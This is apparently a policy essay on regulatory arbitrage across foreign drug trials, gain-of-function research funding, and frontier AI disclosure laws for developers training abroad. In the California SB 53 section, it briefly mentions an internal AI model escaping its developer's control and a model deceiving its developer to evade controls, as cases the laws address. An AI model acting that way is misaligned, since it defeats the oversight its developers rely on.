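Most drugs never reach a marketing application. Lasagna and colleagues found that only 12.5% of the investigational new drug applications filed before 1970 had led to a marketing application by 1975. Companies ended most of the other projects without FDA intervention.

At that rate, if companies test 100 compounds entirely abroad and go to the FDA only for permission to sell, the agency sees 12 or 13 of them. It sees more if the companies come to the United States for Phase 2, because they must then file INDs that include the earlier results. In the Rochester data, companies had stopped testing half of the drugs within about 15 months of starting human trials. If they brought the remaining half to the United States at that point, the FDA would learn of 50 compounds and might never hear of the other 50. If the companies had run all the first tests in the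 United States, the FDA would have a file on all 100.

These rates are half a century old, and today's may well be different. Even if 20% of compounds reached an application, the FDA would still miss 80 of every 100 of those tested only abroad.

The missing compounds aren't a random sample, either. When a company gave up on a drug early, it almost always did so because of what it had learned from giving it to people. Some of those drugs presumably just didn't work, but others will have been harmful. The foreign trials that reach the FDA therefore probably look safer than foreign trials really are. (This is also a problem for the Inspector General's recommendation, which relied on trials in marketing applications to show whether participants had faced extra risk.)

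The low odds of success also weaken the threat of rejection. In the earlier comparison, a firm moved when *S*, its saving, exceeded *M* + *p* × *L*, the cost of moving plus the expected loss from rejection. But a company deciding where to give the first dose will lose *L* only if the drug survives long enough to need the FDA's acceptance. If *q* is the chance of that, the firm moves when

**S > M + q × p × L**

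In the earlier example, the company stayed at home because the $5 million cost of moving and the $20 million expected loss from refusal (20% of $100 million) came to more than the $20 million it would save. If *q* is 12.5%, the expected loss falls to $2.5 million, and the company moves. It would move even if refusal were certain, because the expected loss would then be $12.5 million, and the total of $17.5 million would still be less than the saving.

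### How often inspectors visit

When foreign results do reach the FDA, its reviewers rely mainly on sponsors' statements that they followed GCP, and inspectors check a small sample of sites. The Inspector General found that, in the trials behind drugs and biologics approved in fiscal 2008, inspectors had visited 45 of 6,485 foreign sites (0.7%) and 102 of 5,459 American ones (1.9%). They inspected no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved, and those 52 had 21% of the participants. One of them, Peru, had more than 13,600 participants, the fourth-largest number of any country.

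The rates somewhat understate the FDA's checking. The FDA inspected sites for almost every new product application and favoured those with many patients, where false data could affect the result most. The 0.7% rate counts a site with two patients the same as a site with two thousand. But coverage was still thin. If ten foreign sites had falsified their records and inspectors had picked sites at random, the chance of visiting at least one of the ten would have been about 7% (1 − 0.993¹⁰).

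No newer rate per site is available to set beside these, because the FDA keeps no full list of the places that do research. But GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) reports that inspections of drug research fell from 976 in fiscal 2017 to 537 in fiscal 2022. FDA officials blamed the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. From fiscal 2012 to March 2023, 28% of inspections took place abroad, although about two thirds of the investigators in a subset of drug applications worked there. If that share is typical, inspectors were five to six times as likely to visit an American investigator as a foreign one. (Bollyky cites a study that put 93% of inspections in the United States, but it covered only about half as many inspections as GAO counted over roughly the same years.)

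FDA officials told GAO that they are more interested in American sites because those sites show how a drug works alongside American medical care. That is a good reason if the aim is to judge the drug, but it doesn't help participants in Peru.

Over the same period, inspectors visited ethics boards in the United States 922 times and never visited one abroad. This may be the most awkward gap, because under a scheme like Australia's, only the ethics committee reviews the plan before the first dose.

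More inspections would not be very expensive. In 2008, each one cost about $40,000, whether in the United States or abroad. Inspecting foreign sites at the same rate as American ones would have taken about 76 more visits, or $3 million. Bollyky proposes a fee to pay for inspections of research sites when an IND relies on foreign data. Finding enough inspectors may be harder than finding the money. The FDA had only about 100 for this work, many leave because of the pay and travel, and a new one can need a year of training before working alone.

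Even with more staff, inspectors would mostly arrive too late to protect trial participants. GAO estimates that 77% of inspections supported the review of a marketing application, which generally happens after the research is over.

### Loosening the rules at home

A regulator that can't supervise trials abroad can try to keep them at home by making its own review process less demanding. Data-acceptance rules add to the pressure to do this, because they let a company skip the home regulator's advance review and still use the results.

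Operation TrialBlazer, which HHS announced in June 2026, aims to bring early trials back to the United States. Part of it only clarifies existing policy, such as how little stability data a Phase 1 trial needs. Other parts would reduce requirements by letting companies test some drugs in people after toxicity tests in one animal species instead of two, and reuse data from one product to support a similar one. The FDA hopes to save up to 6 to 12 months by limiting what companies file to what Phase 1 needs. HHS estimates that the whole operation could halve the time trials take, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026).

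FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) outlines the most novel part, a draft pilot scheme with outside reviewers. A company would work with a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or contract research firm. The institution would help prepare the IND and send the FDA written recommendations on the animal tests, manufacturing and trial plan. The FDA would review each part as it came in, and the 30-day clock would start only when the last part arrived. Meanwhile, the company could arrange ethics review and hospital contracts. The FDA would still decide whether the trial could start.

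The FDA (2026) announced the final design on 15 September and began accepting applications. According to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026), the agency planned to choose the outside reviewers by the end of the year and receive the first INDs in 2027, so there are no results yet.

HHS also wants to cut repeated ethics reviews. In a privately funded trial at many hospitals, dozens of boards may each review the same protocol. The FDA is considering a rule that would require one board to review it for all the hospitals.

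There is a good case that much of this removes waste. Karim Mikhail, acting head of the FDA's biologics centre, argues in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that companies send too much data because they fear a clinical hold. Wicks (2026), in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, points out that the pilot is mostly about the work before the 30-day review. When forty boards review the same protocol, the protection for participants is also unlikely to rise in proportion to the number of boards. A trial that stays in the United States under a lighter IND gets more FDA scrutiny than one that goes to Melbourne without any IND. Bollyky thinks that bringing first trials home is the best chance of improving the agency's oversight, and he would let some lower-risk ones start by notification, as in Australia.

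The case against the programme is that the United States is lowering its standards because its competitors have lower ones. HHS justifies the programme largely by competition with China and Australia, and competition can be a reason to drop useful safeguards as well as useless ones. The main worry is the outside reviewers, who would help a company write its application and also assess it for the FDA. The FDA expects companies to pay them directly once the pilot ends. In its request for comments, the FDA asked how to keep the reviewers independent and whether the pilot could "inadvertently compromise" participants' safety. *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that industry groups also wanted clearer guidance on the reviewers' role.

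The institutions themselves would screen for conflicts of interest, and the FDA would treat their recommendations as advice. But Bollyky reports that since the start of fiscal 2025, staffing has fallen by 18% at the FDA's drug centre and 16% at its biologics centre. Reviewers with too many files may rely heavily on recommendations meant only as advice.

Whether lighter review protects more people depends on how many trials it brings back. Suppose the FDA now catches 90% of the dangerous trial plans it reviews, would catch 80% with a lighter review, and reviews none of the plans for trials abroad, where half of all first trials take place. The agency then catches 45% of all dangerous plans. With the lighter review, it would catch more only if the share of first trials held in the United States rose above 56% (0.45 / 0.80). These invented figures ignore the dangerous plans that foreign ethics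 committees stop; counting them would raise the required share. If few trials return, the main effect is weaker protection for people whose trials would have stayed anyway.

The safest reforms are therefore those that save time without removing a check, such as starting contract talks earlier or using one competent ethics board. Cutting animal tests is harder to judge in general, because testing in a second species may add nothing for one drug but reveal a serious danger for another.

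The pilot may not settle the argument. It partly aims to reduce clinical holds, but holds could become rarer because applications improve or because reviewers become more lenient. Counting injuries would be a better test, but serious injuries in Phase 1 are probably too rare for a small pilot to show a difference.

### What the rules do well

Data-acceptance rules are strongest in late trials, which enrol the most people and produce the results a sponsor needs to sell its drug. Suppose 100 compounds enter Phase 1 with 50 people each, 50 enter Phase 2 with 200 each, and 20 enter Phase 3 with 2,000 each, for a total of 55,000 participants. If sponsors apply to market 12 of the compounds, the FDA sees only 12% of the compounds, but their trials enrolled 27,000 people, or 49% of all participants.

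The rules also influence trials that the FDA never sees, because a company must follow GCP before it knows whether its drug will succeed. In the same example, the 20 compounds that reached Phase 3 had 45,000 participants across all their trials, or 82% of the total. All their sponsors, including those of the eight drugs that failed, had a strong reason to meet the FDA's conditions.

Foreign governments that want to attract trials have a reason to adopt the same standards. The Inspector General notes that some countries have modeled their laws on GCP. China joined the International Council for Harmonisation in 2017 and adopted its GCP guideline. Bollyky lists this and a crackdown on falsified data among the steps China took to attract foreign trials. The FDA could not have ordered China to take either step. Patients in China can benefit from those standards even when nobody plans to sell the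 drug in the United States, although the Shanghai gene-editing trial fell well short of them.

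## Did risky pathogen research move abroad, and how did funders respond?

In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), infused two patients with cells he had treated with new genes. The patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, had thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) called him the first scientist known to have tried genetic engineering on people.

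Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that Cline had spent 14 months trying to get UCLA's ethics board to approve a gene treatment. All four outside experts the board consulted thought the treatment was premature. The board formally turned Cline down the day after he finished treating the Italian patient.

Cline had also looked for a way around the rules at home. A separate biosafety committee reviewed work with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. He proposed breaking the DNA up before using it so that the treatment wouldn't need that committee's review. Cook-Deegan thinks this change arguably made the treatment more dangerous and less likely to work. Cline used recombinant DNA anyway, after telling the Israeli hospital and both patients that he wouldn't.

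Two sets of American rules applied to Cline's work abroad. The recombinant DNA guidelines covered any experiment that used molecules made with federal money. The rules on human subjects covered everyone at an institution that had signed an agreement with the government, wherever they worked and whoever funded the work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended several of Cline's grants early, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new applications. He also resigned as head of his department.

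The penalty was heavy, but NIH was lucky to be able to impose it. Officials heard rumours that were going round among blood specialists, and when an NIH ethicist telephoned Cline, he denied everything. A Los Angeles Times reporter broke the story in October. (Both patients lived for more than a decade, thanks to other treatments.)

### Rules that come with the money

Cline hoped to produce a treatment that might eventually have been sold, but much research on dangerous pathogens has no such aim. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the dispute is about work that could make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread. Scientists do this work to learn how a virus might evolve or to prepare vaccines, and it usually leads to a published paper. Papers don't need marketing approval, so the government has no application to reject under a data-acceptance rule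 like the FDA's.

The United States controls this work mainly through grants. NIH (2026) explains that institutions must follow its current guidelines on genetic engineering as a condition of funding. A funded institution must have a registered biosafety committee, report significant accidents within 30 days, and report possible exposures in high-containment laboratories immediately. NIH has proposed extending these requirements to work with natural pathogens and toxins.

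Some American laws apply to research regardless of who funds it. Laboratories in the United States need government permission to hold certain listed pathogens, for example, and export controls limit what they can send abroad. But these laws don't give American officials authority over a foreign laboratory that uses its own samples. Officials need some other leverage over that laboratory, most obviously a grant.

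### The 2014 pause and the Wuhan subaward

On 17 October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for some gain-of-function research. The pause covered projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the respiratory route. The White House also asked researchers with existing projects to stop voluntarily, but the work remained legal. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such projects case by case.

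The disputed case concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied diseases passing from wildlife to people. In 2014 it received a five-year NIH grant to study coronaviruses in Chinese bats. It passed about $600,000 of the grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese state laboratory, to do some of the work. Grant money passed on in this way is called a subaward.

| Date | Event |
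|---|---|
| 2005 | Scientists from the Wuhan Institute and EcoHealth's predecessor publish together on bat coronaviruses |
| June 2014 | The NIH grant begins |
| October 2014 | The White House announces the pause |
| July 2016 | NIH decides that the planned experiments fall outside the pause |
| December 2017 | The pause ends |
| April 2020 | NIH terminates the grant, then reinstates it in July but suspends it |
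| August 2022 | NIH ends the Wuhan subaward because it has not received the laboratory notebooks |
| January 2025 | The health department bars EcoHealth from federal funding for five years |

The 2016 decision is the most contested event in the table. NIH staff noticed that EcoHealth planned experiments with hybrid bat coronaviruses and asked whether the pause applied. EcoHealth argued that it didn't, because the parent viruses weren't known to infect people and similar hybrids had proved less harmful than SARS. NIH accepted this on the condition that EcoHealth stop and tell NIH at once if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent.

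Some of the hybrids later made laboratory mice sicker than the parent virus did. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately, while EcoHealth said it had done so in its 2018 progress report. EcoHealth's next annual report was almost two years late. Critics say the experiments were gain-of-function research by any ordinary meaning of the term. NIH answered that the pause covered only work that researchers could *reasonably expect* to make those viruses more dangerous, a test applied to the plan rather than the result. NIH has a case based on the wording of the pause, but a funder that relies on a forecast needs to be told promptly when it is wrong, and NIH wasn't.

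In November 2021 and again in January 2022, NIH asked EcoHealth, a non-profit in New York, for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks and original electronic files. EcoHealth didn't have them, and the Wuhan Institute never supplied them. NIH had little authority to demand them from the institute, because its agreement was with EcoHealth and the institute received only a subaward. GAO's *Federal Research* (2023) explains that an agency has no direct relationship with the recipient of a subaward.

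NIH also had nothing left to threaten the Wuhan Institute with. The Institute had lost its American money in 2020, so by 2022 *L*, the loss from rejection in the earlier formula, was close to zero. Even before then, the subaward paid only about $120,000 a year to a laboratory that the Chinese state supported.

In January 2023 the US health department's inspector general found that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the grant effectively, and that NIH had not followed its own procedures when it terminated the grant in 2020.

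### Did the pause send the work to Wuhan?

The collaboration began before the pause, so the simple claim that the pause drove this research offshore is wrong. When the White House announced the pause, the two groups had been publishing together for nine years, and the grant, with its Chinese partner, was four months old. The groups worked in China largely because the bats were there.

A weaker claim is that the pause shifted some experiments from American to Chinese laboratories within existing collaborations. That is possible, but scientists had little reason to move federally funded work, because the pause applied to federal money wherever they spent it. An experiment in Wuhan under the EcoHealth grant needed the same decision from NIH as one in North Carolina. To escape the pause by going abroad, a laboratory also had to find a foreign funder.

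Laboratory standards are a more plausible motive. In early 2018, after the pause had ended, EcoHealth and its partners asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund another project on bat coronaviruses. Drafts later released under freedom-of-information law described a lower level of containment as a way to save money. A comment on one draft warned that American researchers would be alarmed to learn that such work might be done at that level in China. As a plan, this comes close to regulatory arbitrage, though DARPA turned the proposal down.

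The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. Even if the virus escaped from a laboratory, that would not show that the American pause had sent the research there, because the collaboration began before the pause. Some pathogen research might still have moved for other reasons if the virus came from a market. NIH has said that the viruses studied under the EcoHealth grant were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it, but that statement can't cover work the Wuhan Institute did with other funding.

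### What a proper count would need

A single grant can't show whether research moved abroad in general. The pause covered few projects, which roughly limits how much research it could have driven abroad. NIH first identified 21 projects under the pause and exempted ten of them over three years. That left at most eleven existing projects with a lasting reason to move, plus any proposals that scientists never wrote because they expected a refusal.

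A better test would compare publications by country before and after October 2014, both on the kind of work the pause covered and on similar work it didn't. Suppose foreign laboratories published 40 papers on the covered work in the three years before the pause and 60 in the three years after. If their papers on other viruses also grew by 50%, the pause probably didn't cause the increase. If papers on other viruses grew by only 10%, the same growth would account for 44 of the 60 papers on the covered work, and research moving abroad might explain the other 16.

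Even that comparison would need care, because papers appear years after the experiments, and a paper with authors in two countries doesn't always show who did the risky part. Laboratory counts are even harder to interpret, because a laboratory that opened after the pause may have been planned before it. Wuhan's maximum-containment laboratory began work after the pause, but China had decided to build it after the SARS outbreak of 2003.

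American spending records can't show how much risky pathogen research moved abroad. GAO looked for federal money that reached three Chinese institutions between 2014 and 2021. It found one direct grant of $200,000 and seven subawards worth over $2 million, two of which funders stopped before paying anything. But grant recipients have to report only subawards of $30,000 or more that they make themselves. For instance, the US Agency for International Development funded the University of California, Davis, which passed some of the money to EcoHealth, which passed some to the Wuhan Institute. Nobody had to report that last payment in the government-wide database.

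According to GAO, federal agencies committed about $1.4 billion to research and development with foreign institutions in fiscal 2020, less than 1% of the roughly $167 billion total. Most of that $1.4 billion presumably has nothing to do with dangerous pathogens.

### The 2025 order and the end of foreign subawards

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order ending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight. The order suspended this funding everywhere else until the government had a new policy.

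The order's domestic suspension was new, but its foreign restrictions were a smaller change. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) describes a 2024 policy that already barred funding for the riskiest categories of work in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela.

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued in June to carry out the order, gave grantees 12 days to check their own research and report anything that met the definition. This included collaborations that involved no NIH money, and NIH would not consider requests for exceptions. American scientists whose projects NIH suspended could not continue them by sending the work to a foreign partner, because the money was frozen there too. Unless they had another funder, they had to stop the research.

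NIH had meanwhile decided to replace all foreign subawards, whether or not they involved pathogens. According to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes, the new system requires the main applicant to be an American institution and gives each foreign partner a separate award, linked to the main one, with its own lead scientist.

This repairs the weakness that the Wuhan case exposed. NIH now has a direct relationship with the foreign laboratory, so it can ask for records without going through a non-profit in New York, and it can cut off one partner without stopping the rest of the project. A laboratory can still refuse to hand over its notebooks, but it would be refusing its funder directly and would probably still have funding to lose.

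The change also affects a lot of harmless research. A malaria study with clinics in three African countries now needs three linked awards, and a small clinic may struggle to manage an American federal grant by itself. NIH also defines a "foreign component" of a project broadly. In May 2026 it confirmed that working with a scientist at a foreign site can count if the collaborators expect to publish together. NIH said this was its longstanding definition, but it matters more now because a foreign component that needs NIH money requires a different kind of application.

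### The policy of July 2026

The executive order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, by early September 2025. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It covers dangerous gain-of-function research and "international research of concern".

| Kind of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
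| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned in every country |
| Research that might turn out to be of that kind | Allowed if a federal review board recommends it |
| Any life-science research in a country of concern, or abroad by a listed institution or person | Banned |
| Research that could threaten health or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the funder assesses the threat and the institution's oversight |

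The ban on countries of concern applies to all life-science research, which the policy defines to include genomics and drug development. If the government lists China, as the 2024 policy did, a federal grant could not pay for a breast cancer study in Shanghai.

Under the new definition, research counts as dangerous if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more harmful, helping it spread, defeating a vaccine or changing which species it infects. The 2025 order covered only research that aimed at or achieved such outcomes, not research that only risked them. The new definition also covers organisms that harm only animals or crops.

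A scientist applying for a grant must state in writing whether the project might meet the definition. If it might, she and a committee at her university analyse the risks and benefits before she applies. If the agency is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan to keep the project from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. The plan then goes to a single federal board of outside specialists and officials, which should respond within 90 days. The board can recommend only projects that scientists have designed, or redesigned, to fall outside the definition, and it can't approve dangerous work in return for better precautions.

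The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is not covered. If a funded project unexpectedly becomes covered, the scientist must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours. This requirement resembles the condition NIH gave EcoHealth in 2016, but adds a deadline and a stated penalty.

Penalties can apply to the whole institution, which may lose its current federal funding and, for up to five years, its eligibility for federal life-science money. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which anyone who deceives the government to get money can owe three times what the government lost.

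For a large university, these threats make *L* very large. Suppose a university receives $100 million a year in federal life-science grants, and one of its scientists is tempted to hide a forbidden project worth $2 million. A five-year ban would cost the university up to $500 million. At that maximum, the university's expected loss from hiding the project exceeds the project's value if the chance of discovery is above 0.4% (2/500). The scientist may still take the risk, because she gets the credit if the work succeeds and the university bears most of the loss if it is discovered. Cook-Deegan concluded from the Cline case and others like it that research moratoria "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals".

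Partner laboratories in other countries must meet American biosafety and biosecurity standards before an agency can fund them. The policy lets each agency choose a risk-based way to check this. Under its rule on foreign trials, the FDA can at least refuse data from a site it can't inspect. NIH has no comparable inspectors for virus laboratories abroad, so it will rely heavily on paperwork from the partner and its government.

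### Did it take effect?

The government was supposed to set up the review board by 18 October 2026 and to publish a list of countries and institutions of concern, along with guidance for universities, by 17 November. The policy also contains a second, looser deadline of January 2027 for agencies' guidance. The Harvard list, with entries up to 16 November, still had the policy under future changes and described flagged research as paused, so the day before the November deadline the policy was working mostly as a ban.

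The guidance would partly relax the rules when it takes effect. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that projects flagged under the 2025 order stay on hold until the guidance and the review board exist, after which scientists can submit them for review. Any delay therefore prolongs the suspension, even for projects the board would eventually clear.

### The microbiologists' objections

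The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) objected that the policy defines several categories of research so broadly that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, who would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and better training. But Segal also saw the policy as a step toward bringing other countries up to American standards. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports that infectious disease experts have similar worries about preparedness.

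SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it harder to tell what the government will fund. The earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens, which a researcher could look up. Under the new ones, she must judge whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood" and whether the consequences could be significant. For example, adapting a human virus to infect mice, a common step before testing a vaccine, changes which species the virus infects. Whether that change could also harm society depends on the virus, and two careful committees might well disagree about it.

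The government replies that the policy doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, and that reviewers should weigh medical benefits against the risks. A definition based on risk can also cover dangerous experiments on unlisted organisms, which is useful because the hybrids in the EcoHealth dispute came from bat viruses not known to infect people. But vague rules with severe penalties tend to discourage more research than they forbid. A university facing a five-year ban will probably tell its scientists to drop borderline projects, and those projects won't appear in a count of rejected grants.

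### Private and foreign money

A scientist with a private funder can still do dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States without breaking this policy. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such work by American institutions would need a new law, and the government has asked a working group to explore the options.

The policy does cover some privately funded research through universities. Any institution that takes federal life-science funding must look for privately funded work of this kind on its premises and report it to its main funding agency every year. It doesn't have to stop the work, though the government "strongly" encourages it to make plans to do so. A company with no federal grants doesn't have to report anything, though the government warns that ignoring the policy might count against it if it later applies for federal money.

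Funding rules can also put pressure on suppliers. By July 2027, scientists with federal grants must order synthetic DNA only from companies that follow the government's screening policy, according to the Harvard list. This gives a DNA company that wants university customers a good reason to comply, even if it has never had a grant.

The United States has tried to control research through funding alone before. From 1980, federal rules in effect barred grants for research on test-tube fertilisation. Scientists continued the work in private clinics, where patients' fees and donations paid for it. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that by withholding money, the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field. In Cook-Deegan's account, the government lost even the ability to monitor the work.

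Virus research is less likely to go the same way, because few patients or investors would pay for it. But the example suggests that the easiest way to avoid the oversight attached to federal money is to replace that money with private funding. American pathogen researchers who did so would not need to move their work abroad to a place like Wuhan.

Foreign scientists backed by their own governments don't need to relocate either. When NIH cut off funding to the Wuhan Institute, it could not stop the research, and it gave up whatever right it had to set conditions or ask for results. The loss of those rights is a weaker argument for continued funding because they had achieved little in Wuhan. NIH got a disputed notification and a report almost two years late, and it never got the notebooks. It could get more from a linked award to a laboratory that depends on the money and lets visitors in.

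If Congress extends the ban to private laboratories, a company that wanted to continue the research would for the first time have a legal reason to move abroad. Lawmakers could respond by applying the ban to American companies and citizens wherever they work. That would still leave out foreign companies with foreign funding, which the government can only encourage to stop.

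## Which AI disclosure rules would still apply if a developer trained abroad?

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly pay for the work themselves, so a government can't control them through grant conditions as it does virus researchers. Its jurisdiction has to rest on where a company trains, runs or sells its model, or on where the company is based. Disclosure laws differ in which of these they use, so a developer that trained abroad would avoid some laws but still be subject to others.

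Training a model means running a huge number of operations to set its *weights*, the numbers that determine its answers. California, New York and the main bill in Congress all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a count that doesn't depend on where the chips are. A hundred thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 12 days to reach that threshold (10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds).

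| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What triggers disclosure | Jurisdictional hook | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Release to a third party; every three months for internal risks | No place named | Covered, in confidential summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Covered if the model has that link |
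| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 | Placing a model on the EU market | The EU market, wherever the company is based | Partly covered, with unclear limits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Bill | Release; every three months for internal risks; yearly registration | Company operating in interstate or foreign commerce | Covered |

### California names no place

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It replaced a stricter 2024 bill that he had vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk can come from a developer's "development,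 storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so the definition covers models the developer never releases.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not specifically mention a developer's activity within California. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. On that wording, a San Francisco company that trains in Japan has the same duties as one that trains in Fresno.

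The US Constitution limits how far California can regulate business beyond its borders, whatever the law's wording. A foreign laboratory with no staff or customers in California could probably ignore the law, but a company headquartered there would have a much harder time arguing that the state can't regulate it.

Of the two kinds of disclosure SB 53 requires about a model, the public one is a transparency report. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* explains that a developer must post this report on its website before or when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party. A developer that never makes its model available to a third party does not have to publish one. A large developer's report must include its assessments of catastrophic risk. Companies that already publish the required information in a system card, the document that often accompanies a new model, meet this requirement,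 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The other kind covers internal use and applies only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Because the rule covers "any" assessment, a developer that assessed nothing would have nothing to summarise. But the law also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal risks, so a developer that skipped the assessments would probably breach its own framework, though it still decides how thorough they are.

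Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, for some kinds of incident, California and New York require a report only if there was actual harm, such as injury or death. A company might therefore not have to tell anyone if an internal model escaped its control but hurt nobody. However, the state laws separately cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

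### New York names itself

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and large ones must register with the state. California has no register, so its officials have to work out which companies its law covers.

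For a developer that trains abroad, the more important difference is that the RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New ...". This geographic limit narrows the law's reach, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that it could also protect the law in court, because judges can strike down state laws that burden trade between states too heavily.

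The limit also leaves unclear how the law treats remote access. Suppose a model runs on servers in Japan and one engineer uses it from an office in Manhattan. New York's law would not apply if a model is considered to operate where its servers are, but that one engineer could bring the whole model under the law if it is considered to operate where people use it. No court has had to decide which reading is correct.

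The final text also dropped the separate test for distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, usually by learning from its answers. According to DLA Piper's summary, the version Hochul signed in December covered a distilled model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended law covers one only if it passes the 10²⁶ threshold itself, which a small model may never do.

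### The European Union regulates its market

The disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. In this respect, the Act resembles the American rule that nobody may sell a new drug without FDA approval. A developer that moves its data centre abroad must still comply unless it stops selling in Europe.

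It is harder to tell whether the Act covers internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, read it as probably covering some, because the rules also apply when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use". In the Act, a system is the working product and a model is the trained component inside it, and they add that a model comes under the rules once a company builds it into such a system. But the Act's definition of putting into service refers to use in the Union, so a company whose staff use a model only in California and Japan has not put it into service in the Union.

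Even for staff in Paris, it isn't certain that the rules would apply. Recital 97 excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided that these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The recital is an explanatory passage that guides courts but creates no duties of its own. A model that helps engineers tidy up code would probably be excluded. A model that produces the training data for a commercial product is arguably essential to that product, though the company would almost certainly call it an internal tool.

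The Act's research exemption covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, so a model that also drafts contracts doesn't qualify. A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. But a developer may use one model for a year to help build the next, and the Act doesn't make clear when that stops being development and becomes use.

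Under the European rules, developers also disclose mostly to officials, whereas California requires them to publish their transparency reports. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, requires a detailed Model Report when a company places one of the riskiest general-purpose models on the market. Kwon and Casper found that the main document for internal systems is the company's high-level safety framework, although the duty to report serious incidents covers a model's whole life.

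### Bills and promises in Washington

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals under consideration in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

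In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte's name is not on the new version.

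The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the fullest disclosure rules of any federal proposal. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly statement of who owns and runs the company. It would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of risks from internal use every three months, report incidents within 72 hours, and pay for an independent audit each year. The very largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess them at least every six months, with access to internal systems and staff.

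Withholding a quarterly summary could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, but failing to register would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A company that spends billions on computing might hardly notice the smaller penalty.

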